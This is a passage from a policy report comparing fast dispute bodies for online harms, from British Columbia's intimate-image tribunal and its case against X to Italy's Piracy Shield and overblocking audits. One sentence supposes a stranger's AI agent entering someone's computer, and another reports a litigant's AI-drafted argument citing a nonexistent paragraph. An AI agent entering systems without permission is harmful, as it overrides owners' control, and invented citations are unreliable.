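| Olympic panels, Court of Arbitration for Sport | One or three arbitrators | Varies; "comfortable satisfaction" in many disciplinary cases | 24 hours | Nine decisions at the 2026 Winter Games | Swiss Federal Supreme Court, on narrow grounds |
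| UK construction adjudication | One adjudicator | More likely than not | 28 days | Roughly 2,000 referrals a year | Full trial or arbitration |

The tribunal's 58 days is a measured average. The times in the last four rows are limits set by the rules, and most can be extended.

### An online tribunal in British Columbia

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 to settle small claims and apartment-building disputes online. Since January 2024 it can also order a person, website or search engine to delete, remove or de-index an intimate image that someone shared without consent. The law covers real pictures, realistic edited photographs and AI deepfakes (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Applying is free, and victims aged 14 or older can apply without an adult.

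The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Intimate Image Protection Order Rules* (2026) let an applicant choose whether to name a respondent. If she names nobody, a tribunal member can decide on her evidence alone, without notifying the platform or the person who posted the image. This without-notice order doesn't lead to an automatic second hearing, but anyone it affects can ask the tribunal to cancel it. The applicant generally has to submit evidence that hurts her case as well as evidence that helps it.

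Naming a respondent can add weeks. The respondent has seven days to answer from the day the papers count as delivered, which for a letter from the tribunal is normally the 20th day. If the respondent is outside Canada, the applicant must deliver the papers herself and has up to 90 days to prove that she did. Deadlines that fall on a weekend move to the next business day, whereas Brazil's electoral court counts weekends during a campaign.

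In the year to March 2025, intimate image claims took an average of 58 days and a median of 42, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The average for all its disputes was 277 days, up from 208 the year before, because claims grew faster than staff. The fast track therefore did its main job of keeping urgent cases out of a worsening queue, but it handled few cases. The tribunal closed 148 intimate image claims that year, 102 of them with a final decision, compared with 6,780 disputes of other kinds. In one month in mid-2026, it received 24 new requests for protection orders, closed 32 and still had 85 open.

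Six weeks is much too long to wait when an image is spreading, although an order issued then can still get the image removed from search results and give the victim a document to send to the next website. The 58 days include the time applicants need to gather evidence and respondents need to answer, so the tribunal would probably save more time by keeping a member on call for cases without a respondent than by asking its members to write decisions faster.

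### The tribunal against X

In March 2025 Eric Regehr, a vice chair of the tribunal, ordered internet companies to delete an intimate image of a woman the tribunal calls TR. X blocked the image in Canada by mid-April but left it visible everywhere else. TR, who had no lawyer, asked the tribunal to penalize X. She had trouble serving the papers on X, which did not respond until July.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Re X Corp* (2025) explains why Regehr imposed the maximum penalty of C$100,000 on September 4. X argued that a province's power ends at its borders. Regehr replied that this was a constitutional question, which the tribunal may not decide, so he had to presume the law valid. That made the case simple, because X had not removed the image as he had ordered. He called geoblocking "really not a solution at all", since most of the world could still see the image and Canadians could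 reach it through a VPN.

The penalty could not have put much pressure on X. An organization can be fined up to C$5,000 a day, but each penalty order is capped at C$100,000, which a company fined the daily maximum would reach in 20 days. Regehr counted 92 days of noncompliance. After the twentieth day, X faced no further penalty until TR made a new application.

She sought a second penalty and lost. X had asked a court to review the first, a step that British Columbia's attorney general called deeply disturbing (CFJC Today, *B.C. Attorney General ‘deeply disturbed’ by social media giant’s intimate image case*, 2025). X also gave the tribunal far more evidence than before, including an expert's opinion that the image would be legal in the United States. On November 2, 2026, Regehr found that X had still not obeyed the strict terms of the order but had made "every reasonable effort" by geoblocking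 (Steacy, *X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*, 2026). He refused a second penalty on the grounds of comity, as in the Australian case about the Wakeley video. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that he had reversed the first fine. Steacy, who gives the fuller account, describes only the refusal of a second one and notes that the court has not published a ruling on the first.

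The later decision is the more careful of the two. But after 20 months of proceedings, TR had little more than the Canadian block that X had set up within weeks. X bears some of the blame. In 2025 it filled in one box on a form and ignored several invitations to add evidence. A fast written procedure relies on both sides to make their best arguments the first time, and a company that spent about US$119,000 on lawyers for the second round could easily afford to lose the first. (It asked for TR to pay those fees, and Regehr refused.)

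TR's 2025 argument, which she drafted partly with AI, also had problems. The argument quoted paragraph 150 of a judgment that has only 124 paragraphs. The tribunal's rules now forbid citing nonexistent cases. A body that hears people without lawyers needs staff who can catch such mistakes before a tribunal member reads the file.

The tribunal's safeguard for outsiders did work. Regehr had canceled the part of his original order that covered another image after someone outside the case objected. But the tribunal had no quick way to send a hard legal question to a court. Regehr noted in 2025 that the worldwide order in Google v. Equustek came from a court's general power to grant injunctions, while his own powers came only from a statute. British Columbia's *Intimate Images Protection Act* (2023) also lets people apply to the province's Supreme Court for an injunction, which may be a better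 route for a victim who needs an image blocked beyond Canada.

### A commissioner in Singapore

Singapore gave similar work to a regulator. Government researchers had found that platforms failed to deal immediately with more than half of legitimate complaints about harmful posts, according to Reuters' *New Singapore law empowers commission to block harmful online content* (2025). *Singapore readies online safety law as minister flags slow platform response times* (Galvez, 2026) reported that the law minister, Edwin Tong, called response times of two to five days "way too long".

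Singapore's Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on November 5, 2025, and the Online Safety Commission opened on June 29, 2026. The Act lists 13 kinds of harm, but the first phase covers only five, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026): online harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them), the abuse of intimate images, and child abuse images. A separate category for deceptive synthetic material about a person will come in a later phase. Until then, a victim of a non-sexual deepfake would need to show that it also amounted to one of the covered harms, such as harassment.

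Once a victim reports a harm, the commissioner can issue a direction to stop or limit it with only "reason to suspect" that it happened, rather than proof, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026*. A direction can require a platform to restrict material within Singapore, give the victim a right of reply or shut out the person responsible. The commission can also help victims find out who harmed them so that they can sue. Few of the other bodies offer this help, which is valuable when the uploader is anonymous.

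Such a low threshold suits intimate images, where a mistake usually does little harm. It is harder to defend for harassment, because people can describe harsh criticism of themselves as harassment and because review is not especially quick. The commission has no deadlines of its own, although it sets them for the people it directs. According to Singapore Law Watch, a dissatisfied party has 14 days to ask the commission to reconsider, and then two weeks to go to an appeal panel.

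No figures on the commission's reports, directions or response times had come to light by early December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it acts faster than the two to five days that the minister complained about. It should be able to, because it doesn't have to arrange a hearing or wait for a respondent.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which is meant to keep the company from punishing the Board for unwelcome rulings. The Board's members include lawyers, academics and former politicians. Users can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases, but the Board chooses which to take. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not.

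The Board's ruling on the Scottish councillor's deepfake came ten months after a Facebook user posted the video. The Board normally allows itself 90 days from announcing a case. If it kept to that here, about seven months had already passed before its clock started. Two other recent rulings on AI videos took about as long:

- In September 2025 an Instagram user posted a sexualized deepfake of a woman. The Oversight Board found that Meta's software had flagged it the next day without sending it to a person for priority review. The Board announced its order to remove the video in June 2026, according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026).
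- A fake video of damaged buildings in Haifa, from a supposed news outlet that was really a group in the Philippines, drew about 700,000 views during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the Board's ruling the following March.

Meta's Oversight Board has an expedited procedure that takes between 48 hours and 30 days. It first used this in December 2023, for two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas, one of a bombed hospital and one of a hostage. Meta's software had removed both. The Board announced the cases on December 7, skipped public comments to save time, and ruled 12 days later that the videos should stay up with a warning screen. Meta had already restored them with one by then.

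Twelve days would have been a large improvement for the councillor, but only if someone had put the video before the Board in its first week. The councillor could not do that because Meta had not yet reviewed the video. The Board also turns away almost everyone who appeals, and faster deliberation would not help those people. In 2023 users sent it nearly 400,000 appeals and it issued 53 decisions.

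The Board is more useful for correcting rules that produce many bad decisions at once. On the same day as the councillor's ruling, it overturned Meta's refusal to remove a fake video of a female campaigner. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the post up because its rule on unwanted manipulated images did not cover misrepresentation of what a person had done. In the Instagram case, the Board said that Meta should treat sexualized AI impersonations as "non-consensual by default". If Meta adopts that rule, its reviewers can remove such videos without waiting for each woman to report hers. That would save far more time than any expedited hearing.

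### Europe's out-of-court bodies

The European Union has tried to offer ordinary users the kind of review that the Oversight Board gives a few dozen. Under article 21 of its Digital Services Act, anyone in the EU can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account. The challenge goes to a private body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform generally pays the body's fees. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, an article written from inside one of these bodies, counts nine bodies in their network.

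Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act examined more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Platforms reversed their own decisions in about 30% of internal appeals. People who go to a second body probably have stronger complaints, so the higher rate does not show that outside reviewers are more generous.

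Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin that the Oversight Board's trust helped to set up, received almost 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, but only about 3,300 fell within its remit. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reports that YouTube sent the Centre no content, so it could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about that service. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. By the end of that period, the share of cases in which platforms supplied the content had stopped rising, and the Centre complained that they did not supply it in the vast majority of account suspensions.

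Reviewers under Article 21 cannot judge a post they cannot see. Their rulings do not bind the platforms, and the 90-day limit is far too long for a campaign or a viral image. Article 21 works best as a cheap way to correct wrongful removals after someone else has made a fast decision. It would work better if platforms automatically lost when they withheld evidence.

### Olympic panels

The Court of Arbitration for Sport has sent a temporary tribunal to every Olympics since 1996, because winning a case after the Games have ended does very little for an athlete. An athlete files a short form, the tribunal's president picks one or three arbitrators from an existing list, and the parties bring their evidence to a hearing the same day or the next. The panel must usually decide within 24 hours of the application, but it can announce the result first and write its reasons later. In extremely urgent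 cases, the president can suspend the challenged decision before hearing the other side.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport promises athletes and federations free access in *CAS at the Olympic Winter Games Milano-Cortina 2026* (2026). At those Games, the tribunal issued nine decisions, which Ross, Lebbon and colleagues summarize in *CAS Ad Hoc Division at Milano Cortina 2026* (2026). A separate division decides doping cases within 24 to 48 hours.

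The CAS Ad Hoc Division can work quickly partly because its jurisdiction is narrow. It hears only disputes that arise during the Games or in the ten days before the opening ceremony. Aleksandr Bolshunov, a Russian cross-country skier, asked it to overturn a December 24 decision that denied him neutral status. Sports Law Expert's *The CAS Ad Hoc Division Does Not Have Jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the tribunal refused to hear him because the dispute arose too early. The limit was hard on Bolshunov, but because it is clear, arbitrators can turn away such cases without a long argument over jurisdiction.

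The tribunal can handle a dispute about expression if the rule is already written. On February 12, 2026, officials withdrew the Ukrainian skeleton racer Vladyslav Heraskevych because he intended to wear a helmet with portraits of Ukrainian athletes killed in the war. He filed his challenge at 16:30 that day, according to Malta Sport's *CAS Ad hoc Division in Milano receives formal complaint* (2026). Nobody disputed what was on the helmet, and guidelines on athletes' expression already existed. The tribunal denied the application. The Inquisitor's *CAS ad hoc Division denies Heraskevych's application* (2026), a hostile account, accused the tribunal of siding with the International Olympic Committee and leaving questions about the proceedings unanswered. Speed makes that suspicion harder to dispel because the public sees the result before the reasons.

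### Pay now, argue later

In British construction, main contractors held back payment, and subcontractors could go bankrupt before a court heard them. Since 1998, under the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, either side of most construction contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator is usually a surveyor, engineer or lawyer, named in the contract or nominated by a professional body. The contract must set a timetable meant to have an adjudicator in place within seven days. The decision is due within 28 days of the referral, or 42 if the party who started the case agrees.

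The loser must comply with the adjudicator's decision immediately. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement finally resolves the dispute. A court that later hears the case starts afresh, but most losers never bring a case. Judges enforce adjudicators' decisions quickly and refuse only on narrow grounds, mainly that the adjudicator had no jurisdiction or acted unfairly.

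Courts will enforce an adjudicator's decision even when it is plainly wrong. In Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen (2000), an adjudicator miscalculated and ordered Bouygues to pay its subcontractor, Dahl-Jensen, about £208,000. On the correct figures, Dahl-Jensen owed Bouygues about £141,000. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was still binding because the adjudicator had answered the right question in the wrong way. But Dahl-Jensen was in liquidation and could probably never have repaid the money, so the court suspended the payment.

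That exception matters more for AI than the rule does. "Pay now, argue later" is fair when the loser can recover the money. But if a comedian takes down a video before an election and wins the dispute afterward, few people will still want to watch it.

Construction lawyers also complain that the party who starts the case can prepare for months and file just before Christmas, leaving the other side a few days to answer. A campaign could do the same by filing a stack of complaints on the last Friday before a vote.

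### Why AI cases are harder

Olympic panels and construction adjudicators know who the parties are before any dispute begins. Athletes accept arbitration when they enter the Games, and Parliament has written a right to adjudication into builders' contracts. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake has no agreement with the person who made it and often cannot find out who that is. British Columbia lets her apply without a respondent, but then nobody presents the opposing case.

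An athlete's consent to arbitration may also mean little, because athletes who refuse to sign the arbitration clause cannot compete. In Semenya v. Switzerland (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that Swiss judges had reviewed a sports arbitration award too lightly, partly because the runner Caster Semenya had had no real choice about arbitration. If an AI company put a similar clause in its terms of service, courts would have good reason to review the resulting awards closely.

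These bodies also decide simpler questions than some AI cases raise. An adjudicator works from a contract and invoices, and an Olympic panel works from a rulebook and a decision that a federation has just made. It is usually nearly as simple to decide whether a woman consented to a nude image of herself or whether a campaign labeled a video. It is much harder to decide whether Meta's feeds favored one presidential candidate, and an adjudicator with an engineer's help might not manage it in 28 days.

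Finally, someone must be able to enforce the ruling. Olympic organizers control the start list, and a British court can seize a contractor's assets. But the British Columbia tribunal could neither remove the image from X's servers nor impose a fine large enough to matter to the company.

Disputes between businesses fit these models better. Suppose a hospital rents an AI service and the developer cuts it off after an apparent malfunction. Both sides are known, their contract sets out when the developer may suspend the service, and each has logs. They could agree in advance on an adjudicator with the technical knowledge to rule within a day, and the loser could later be compensated for at least some of its losses. By contrast, the owner of a computer that a stranger's AI agent has just entered has no contract with anyone who could stop the agent.

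## How often do fast orders remove lawful material?

British Columbia's tribunal canceled part of an order after an outsider objected. Most people who lose lawful material to a fast order never get the order changed, and some never find out what happened. Overblocking is the removal or blocking of lawful material, either by a mistaken order or as a side effect of a correct one. There was no known measurement of overblocking for deepfakes as of early December 2026, so the best evidence comes from copyright, hate speech, terrorist content and pirated football broadcasts.

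### Three causes

Sometimes an official misjudges the material, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner did with Chris Elston's post. Sometimes the official is right about the target, but the order also blocks other material, such as every website that shares a server with an unlawful one. And sometimes a platform that fears a fine deletes a doubtful post no official has reviewed. Better judges would make fewer misjudgments, but they can't stop a platform from deleting a post before any judge sees it.

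Platforms have a strong incentive to remove posts without checking them, because checking costs money. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 complaints, of which 100 are justified. Each post is worth $1 to the platform, a careful check costs $3, and leaving up an unlawful post costs $50 in fines on average, close to the figure in the earlier calculation for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

| What the platform does | Cost to the platform | Lawful posts removed |
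|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything up | $5,000 | 0 |
| Checks every post | $3,100 | 0 |
| Removes everything | $1,000 | 900 |

Removing every post is by far the cheapest choice for the platform, even though nine in ten are lawful. Checking them would become cheaper only if each wrongful removal cost the platform more than about $2.33 in fines or lost customers. Most removal laws impose no fine for wrongful removal.

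Real platforms do not always behave this way. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, gave social networks 24 hours or seven days to remove illegal posts, with fines of up to €50 million. In the first half of 2018 Twitter received 264,000 complaints and acted on 11% of them, according to Digiday's *‘Before, it was a black box’*. YouTube acted on about 58,000, or 27%, of the items reported to it, according to figures compiled by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. These figures do not show how many of the removed posts were lawful. The fines punished a systematic failure to handle complaints, so a single mistake cost a platform very little. That is a good reason to fine platforms for bad procedures rather than for individual posts.

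### What the audits measured

Copyright has the longest record of fast removals. American law protects a host from liability for its users' infringements if it removes material when a copyright owner sends a notice. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, first published in 2016, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017) took a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them automated. About 4% of the sampled requests targeted something that was clearly not the work in question. Another 28% were "questionable" for reasons such as possible fair use or a badly completed notice (TorrentFreak, *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*).

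A second sample covered requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses. According to a summary of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, 72% of these requests were questionable. One person sent more than half of the sample, and all of her requests were problematic. Excluding her requests, 36.8% were questionable. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were "even worse on average" than software, but that automation produced too many notices for people to review properly.

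Not every questionable notice removed a lawful page, because some of the material infringed copyright and Google rejected some requests. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also fairly objects that the notices went mostly to Google, so the rate doesn't describe takedowns in general. The study is better evidence about the quality of complaints than about the number of mistaken removals.

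Audits of hate-speech removals have the opposite weakness. For *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), The Future of Free Speech had legal experts assess deleted comments from France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% were lawful, depending on the sample, with the highest share in Germany. The comments came from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels, according to the researchers' article in Tech Policy Press.

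These percentages can't show that the laws cause massive overblocking, because a newspaper may delete insults from its Facebook page to keep discussion civil, and the platforms ban plenty of lawful material under their own rules. To isolate the effect of a law, researchers would have to compare similar pages before and after it, or in countries with and without it. The audit does show that very few of the deleted comments were illegal, so a government cannot use a high removal count to measure how much crime it has stopped.

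Appeals data cover only removals that someone challenged, so the reversal rates for EU platforms, about 30% in internal appeals and 52% before outside bodies, are weak evidence about the rest. Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report 2024 on addressing terrorist content online published* (2025) and *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) show how much this limitation matters. Their figures cover items that German hosts removed under their own preventive measures against terrorist content.

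| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | 16,771 | 10,562 |
| Complaints from users | 141 | 42 |
| Items reinstated | 20 | 7 |
| Reinstated, as a share of complaints | 14% | 17% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.12% | 0.07% |

The hosts made seven mistakes in 2025 if everyone with a good case complained, or about 1,760 if those who stayed silent had cases as good as those who complained. The true number is probably in between, because many people who post terrorist propaganda know why it was removed. A host could narrow the range cheaply by having someone independent check a random sample of a few hundred removals.

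The most worrying figure on the EU's one-hour orders comes from Germany's federal police, who issued 245 of them in 2025. Recipients objected to six, and all six objections succeeded, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the 2.4% of orders they represent is only a minimum for that rate.

The police had issued 482 orders the year before. Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, attributes the fall to hosts removing more terrorist content after referrals, the requests that police usually send before an order. German police sent 29,792 referrals in 2025, up from 7,240 in 2023, and hosts complied with more than nine in ten. The count of successful objections to orders excludes mistaken referrals, so a country can report fewer orders and fewer errors while removing more material.

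### Italy's 30-minute blocks

Piracy Shield, Italy's system for blocking pirated football streams, is much faster than any of the tribunals in this field. Serie A, the top football league, had a software company build it and donated it to AGCOM, the communications regulator. It went live in February 2024. After AGCOM issues an interim order, broadcasters and other approved rights holders add new targets to it as streams appear. They upload evidence and an internet address or domain name, which the system automatically forwards to internet providers. The providers must block the address or domain within 30 minutes, and neither they nor AGCOM assess the report first.

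The orders block lawful sites mainly when they target IP addresses. An IP address identifies a machine that can hold dozens of unrelated websites, and an internet provider that blocks the address cuts off all of them. Hosting companies also recycle addresses, so when a pirate leaves, the next customer inherits the block, as APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) explains. In the system's first month, blocking one address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy.

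Blocking a domain name can also block lawful services. At 18:56 on October 19, 2024, a rights holder reported drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain that helps run Google Drive and YouTube. Both services went down in Italy for several hours. AGCOM told parliament in its *Nota sulla piattaforma Piracy Shield* (2024) that the rights holder had reversed the block the same day, and that AGCOM had formally warned DAZN, a sports streaming company, to be more careful. The effects still lasted through the next day because the servers that translate domain names into addresses temporarily store old answers.

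In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues measured how AGCOM's blocks affected other websites. AGCOM does not publish its blocklist, so they used a leaked copy and checked it against two websites that reveal whether a given address is on the list. Their verified list, as of June 4, 2025, contained 10,918 addresses and 42,654 domain names. They then searched internet records for other sites that depended on them and found 7,114 site names that the blocks still affected. Of these, 1,931 responded, and the researchers opened each of those pages by hand. They classified 510 as legitimate sites unrelated to streaming and 617 as streaming sites, and could not classify the other 804.

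Blocks on 131 addresses caused 508 of the 510 cases. Those addresses were about 1.2% of the ones still on the list, so a regulator could truthfully report that almost 99% of its address blocks had caused no confirmed damage. The affected sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery, along with 19 Albanian sites on a single address. Affected domains had been blocked for about 320 days on average, while a football match lasts about two hours.

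The count is a minimum, because the researchers could not see every website and looked mostly at web pages rather than email or other services. They also assumed that every domain name on the blocklist had carried pirated streams, so their 510 includes lawful sites blocked as a side effect of correct reports but not small sites that were falsely reported. Nobody outside AGCOM can yet measure how many reports were wrong.

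The small number of complaints about AGCOM's blocking orders is weak evidence that they spare lawful sites, because the blocklist is secret. Commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio told Biondi, in *Cloudflare shows it wants to stop piracy*, that about 60,000 orders had produced only two complaints, and that there would be thousands if the system were really cutting off innocent sites. But a shop in Lyon that lost its Italian visitors would have no reason to suspect an Italian football block. Sommese and colleagues contacted a Portuguese hosting provider whose customers had lost email contact with Italy. The provider had noticed the problem and asked for a new address without knowing that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one.

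Italy has changed the rules several times. In October 2024, parliament allowed blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity, without defining the word, and gave owners a way to ask for unblocking within five days. In July 2025, AGCOM extended fast blocking to film premieres and other programs. Marchisotti and Ciapparelli (2025), in *AGCOM amends the Regulation on the protection of copyright*, report that rights holders must now avoid targets with a high risk of overblocking, and that AGCOM can suspend those who break the rules. These new duties are worthwhile. Owners have 10 days to appeal, but the block stays in place during the appeal. The rules also provide for reactivating addresses after six months, which is a very long time for a measure meant to protect a live match.

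Piracy Shield keeps growing, and by October 2026 it had blocked more than 121,000 domains and 20,000 addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.2 million for refusing to take part. Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* reports that a court in Rome upheld the fine in the summer of 2026, rejecting arguments that AGCOM had not checked the reports or weighed free expression, and that Cloudflare will appeal. Vitale's *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (2026) reports that Elisa Giomi, the only AGCOM commissioner to vote against the fine, has publicly disputed the official figures on the system.

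The benefits of blocking are uncertain. An industry survey reported in *Italy* (Pekic, 2026) found that 37% of Italians pirated films, sport or television in 2025, down 4% from the year before, but new fines for viewers may explain some of the fall. Pirates can also move to a new address within minutes, which the nunnery can't do. Of the 6,630 blocked domains that Sommese and colleagues could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list.

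Court-ordered blocks can also remove lawful material. Spain's football league has a court order for its blocks, yet a study reported in *Spain's LALIGA blocks knocked out 500,000+ websites* (Stan, 2026) found that they affected more than 500,000 legitimate sites, including those of Amnesty and Greenpeace. In France, a regulator used to verify each target, and each block lasted only for a set period. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit probably explains why few people there complained of collateral damage. A rapid adjudication body that blocked the IP address of an AI nudification site could also cut off any clinic or school on the same server. It should instead order the hosting company to disable that one site, and block the address only if the host refuses and no one else is using it.

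### Why France rejected the Avia law

In 2020 the French parliament passed a law named after the legislator Laetitia Avia. It required large platforms to remove "clearly illegal" hateful content within 24 hours of a complaint (Library of Congress, 2020). It also required hosts and publishers to remove terrorist content and child sexual abuse material within one hour of an official request. The Constitutional Council struck down both requirements before they took effect (Conseil constitutionnel, *Décision n° 2020-801 DC du 18 juin 2020*, 2020).

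The Council accepted that the state could restrict such material. It objected to the one-hour rule because officials alone decided what was illegal and an appeal did not suspend their request. A host had no time to get a judge's ruling within the hour, and it risked a year in prison and a €250,000 fine if it refused, according to the translation published by Patrick Breyer, a German politician and digital rights campaigner.

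Under the 24-hour rule, a complaint from anyone was enough to trigger the platform's duty to act. The platform had to judge the reported material against many criminal offenses, some of which depend heavily on context, however many complaints arrived at once. It could be fined up to €250,000 for each failure, even the first. Without waiting for data on removals, the Council concluded that platforms would remove whatever people reported, whether or not it was clearly illegal, which is the incentive described in the table above.

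One-hour orders remained possible after the ruling. A year later the EU adopted its own one-hour rule for terrorist content, and in August 2022 the Council upheld the French law that put it into practice. This time an independent official could check the orders, and if a host or author challenged one, an administrative judge had to rule within 72 hours. The Council has therefore tolerated very fast removal when a judge reviews challenges within days, which is a sensible rule for other countries to copy.

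### The cost of refusing

Victims' unsuccessful removal requests leave much less of a record than removed posts do. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which keeps a list of studies on excessive removal, notes that comparable data from people harmed by online content are missing. This skews the debate, because a study that counted only wrongful removals would find no errors by a platform that ignored every complaint.

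Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. The experiment was small and covered one platform before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the difference was large. X faced legal liability if it ignored a copyright notice, while its nudity rule was only its own policy. The threat of a fine can lead platforms to remove lawful material, but without that threat they may not act on reports.

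A delay of a few hours also matters. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that a typical post on Twitter gets half of all its views within about 80 minutes. If the rate of new views keeps halving every 80 minutes, removing a post after one hour prevents about 59% of its views, after three hours 21%, and after a day almost none. Viral posts keep getting views for longer. False claims also tend to spread faster than corrections. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that true ones took roughly six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

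None of these posts was an election deepfake, and Twitter's feed has changed since then. But the figures are still a serious argument for acting within an hour or two, and against a 48-hour deadline for political material.

### Notice and restoration

The easiest safeguard is to tell the uploader immediately after the removal, with the reason and a way to object, which does not delay the order. In a case about sexual images, the notice should leave out anything that identifies the person who complained. When an order blocks addresses, the notice has to reach the hosting company, which knows who else uses them. Sommese and colleagues also want AGCOM to publish its list. That would be fine for football streams, but a public list of pages with stolen nude photographs would help people find them.

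Notice alone won't produce many objections. An American who challenges a copyright removal has to give the complainant a name and address and agree to be sued, which deters people with good cases. The German hosts received one complaint for every 250 removals in 2025. A rapid body should therefore check a sample of its own orders rather than rely on objections to find its mistakes.

Restoration helps only if it is as quick as removal. If a campaign video has a half-life of 80 minutes, almost nobody will see it when it returns after two days. The platform should then show it again as if it were new, which would give the speaker back at least part of the audience. Orders against political material could also lapse after 24 hours unless the complainant persuades someone independent to extend them. Orders against nude images should stay in force by default, because restoring an image by mistake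 would expose the victim again.

### Penalties for false complaints

American copyright law already lets people sue over false takedown notices, but the remedy has been weak. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Lenz sued. In 2015 an appeals court held that Universal had to consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief that the video infringed was enough, even if unreasonable. Under that rule, senders who don't look closely face little risk of liability. The parties settled in 2018, 11 years after the removal.

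Penalties work better against people and companies that complain often. In the image-search sample, leaving out one woman's requests halved the share that were questionable. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must, after a warning, stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently sends obviously unfounded ones. AGCOM's new power to suspend rights holders is based on the same idea. A broadcaster that lost its access to Piracy Shield for a weekend of matches would probably check its next report more carefully than one that got a warning letter.

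A frightened teenager who reports a nude image should not face a fine if she gets a detail wrong. Individuals should be penalized only if there is proof that they knew the complaint was false. Campaigns and companies have lawyers, so they can reasonably owe compensation for careless complaints as well as knowingly false ones, including to speakers who would otherwise have to prove what their lost audience was worth.

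### Labels and reduced distribution

A label leaves the material up, so a mistaken label does much less damage than a mistaken removal. Martel and Rand's *Fact-Checker Warning Labels Are Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-Checkers* (2024) reports 21 experiments with American participants, in which labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. A realistic video may be harder to dismiss than a headline, even with a label.

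Labels are most useful when the evidence is weak. In the earlier example, leaving up an unlawful video did 100 units of harm and removing a lawful one did 40. If a label prevents a quarter of the harm from an unlawful video and does 4 units of harm to a lawful speaker, labeling is the best choice when the video has between about a 14% and 32% chance of being unlawful. Above that range, removal is better. For a nude image, a label prevents almost none of the harm, because viewers still see the woman's body after reading that the picture is fake.

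Platforms can also show a post to fewer people while a rapid body decides. This slows a false claim without deleting it, and the platform can lift the limit within minutes. But the uploader may never notice, and outsiders can't easily check whether the platform has obeyed, as Brazil's electoral court discovered with Meta. An order to reduce distribution should come with the same notice and expiry date as a removal order, and require the platform to hand over the post's hourly view counts.

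## Who can turn a fast body to political ends?

The broadcasters in Italy cut off a nunnery's website by accident, but a minister with the same power could deliberately cut off a critic. Political capture is the use of a body's powers to serve officeholders, parties or other interests instead of its legal purpose. It can happen without a bribe or a broken rule, so it is harder to prove than a mistake.

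### Four routes to capture

A government can control a fast body most directly by choosing its members or keeping the power to dismiss them. It can also leave independent judges in place and control which complaints reach them, by letting only officials file or by pursuing one party's posts and ignoring another's. Vague grounds for removing posts, such as "insult", let even an honest official treat ordinary criticism as unlawful. When the body hears only one side or keeps its orders secret, nobody is there to object that a complaint is political.

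Ordinary courts have these weaknesses too, but have more time to correct for them. In a fast body, one appointee often rules alone. If the vote is in two days, a complaint that waits three days because it is last in the queue has in effect failed. A judge with an hour to rule will tend to accept the applicant's reading of a vague law, and a speaker who never receives the order cannot appeal before polling day.

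Speed also makes the prospect of reversal a weaker deterrent. If a video's remaining audience halves every six hours, as in the earlier example, an appeal panel that restores it 48 hours after removal saves only 0.4% of the views it would still have received. A politician with a hopeless case therefore gains almost as much from applying as one with a good case, unless losing the appeal carries a penalty.

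### India's Sahyog portal

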